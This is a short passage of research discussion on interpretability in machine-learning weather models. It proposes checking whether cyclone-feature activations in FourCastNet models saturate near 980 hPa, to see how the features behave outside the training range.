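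The feature studies of GraphCast and Aurora all used weather from the recent past, and none ran a network with a uniformly warmer ocean. A feature that follows cyclones in ERA5 might behave differently over such an ocean. The FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones offer a direct test of how features behave outside the training range, because their storms are known to stop deepening near 980 hPa. If the activation of a cyclone feature in those networks also levelled off near that pressure, the networks would have no internal representation of a stronger storm. If it kept rising, the information would be present but the later layers would not be using it.
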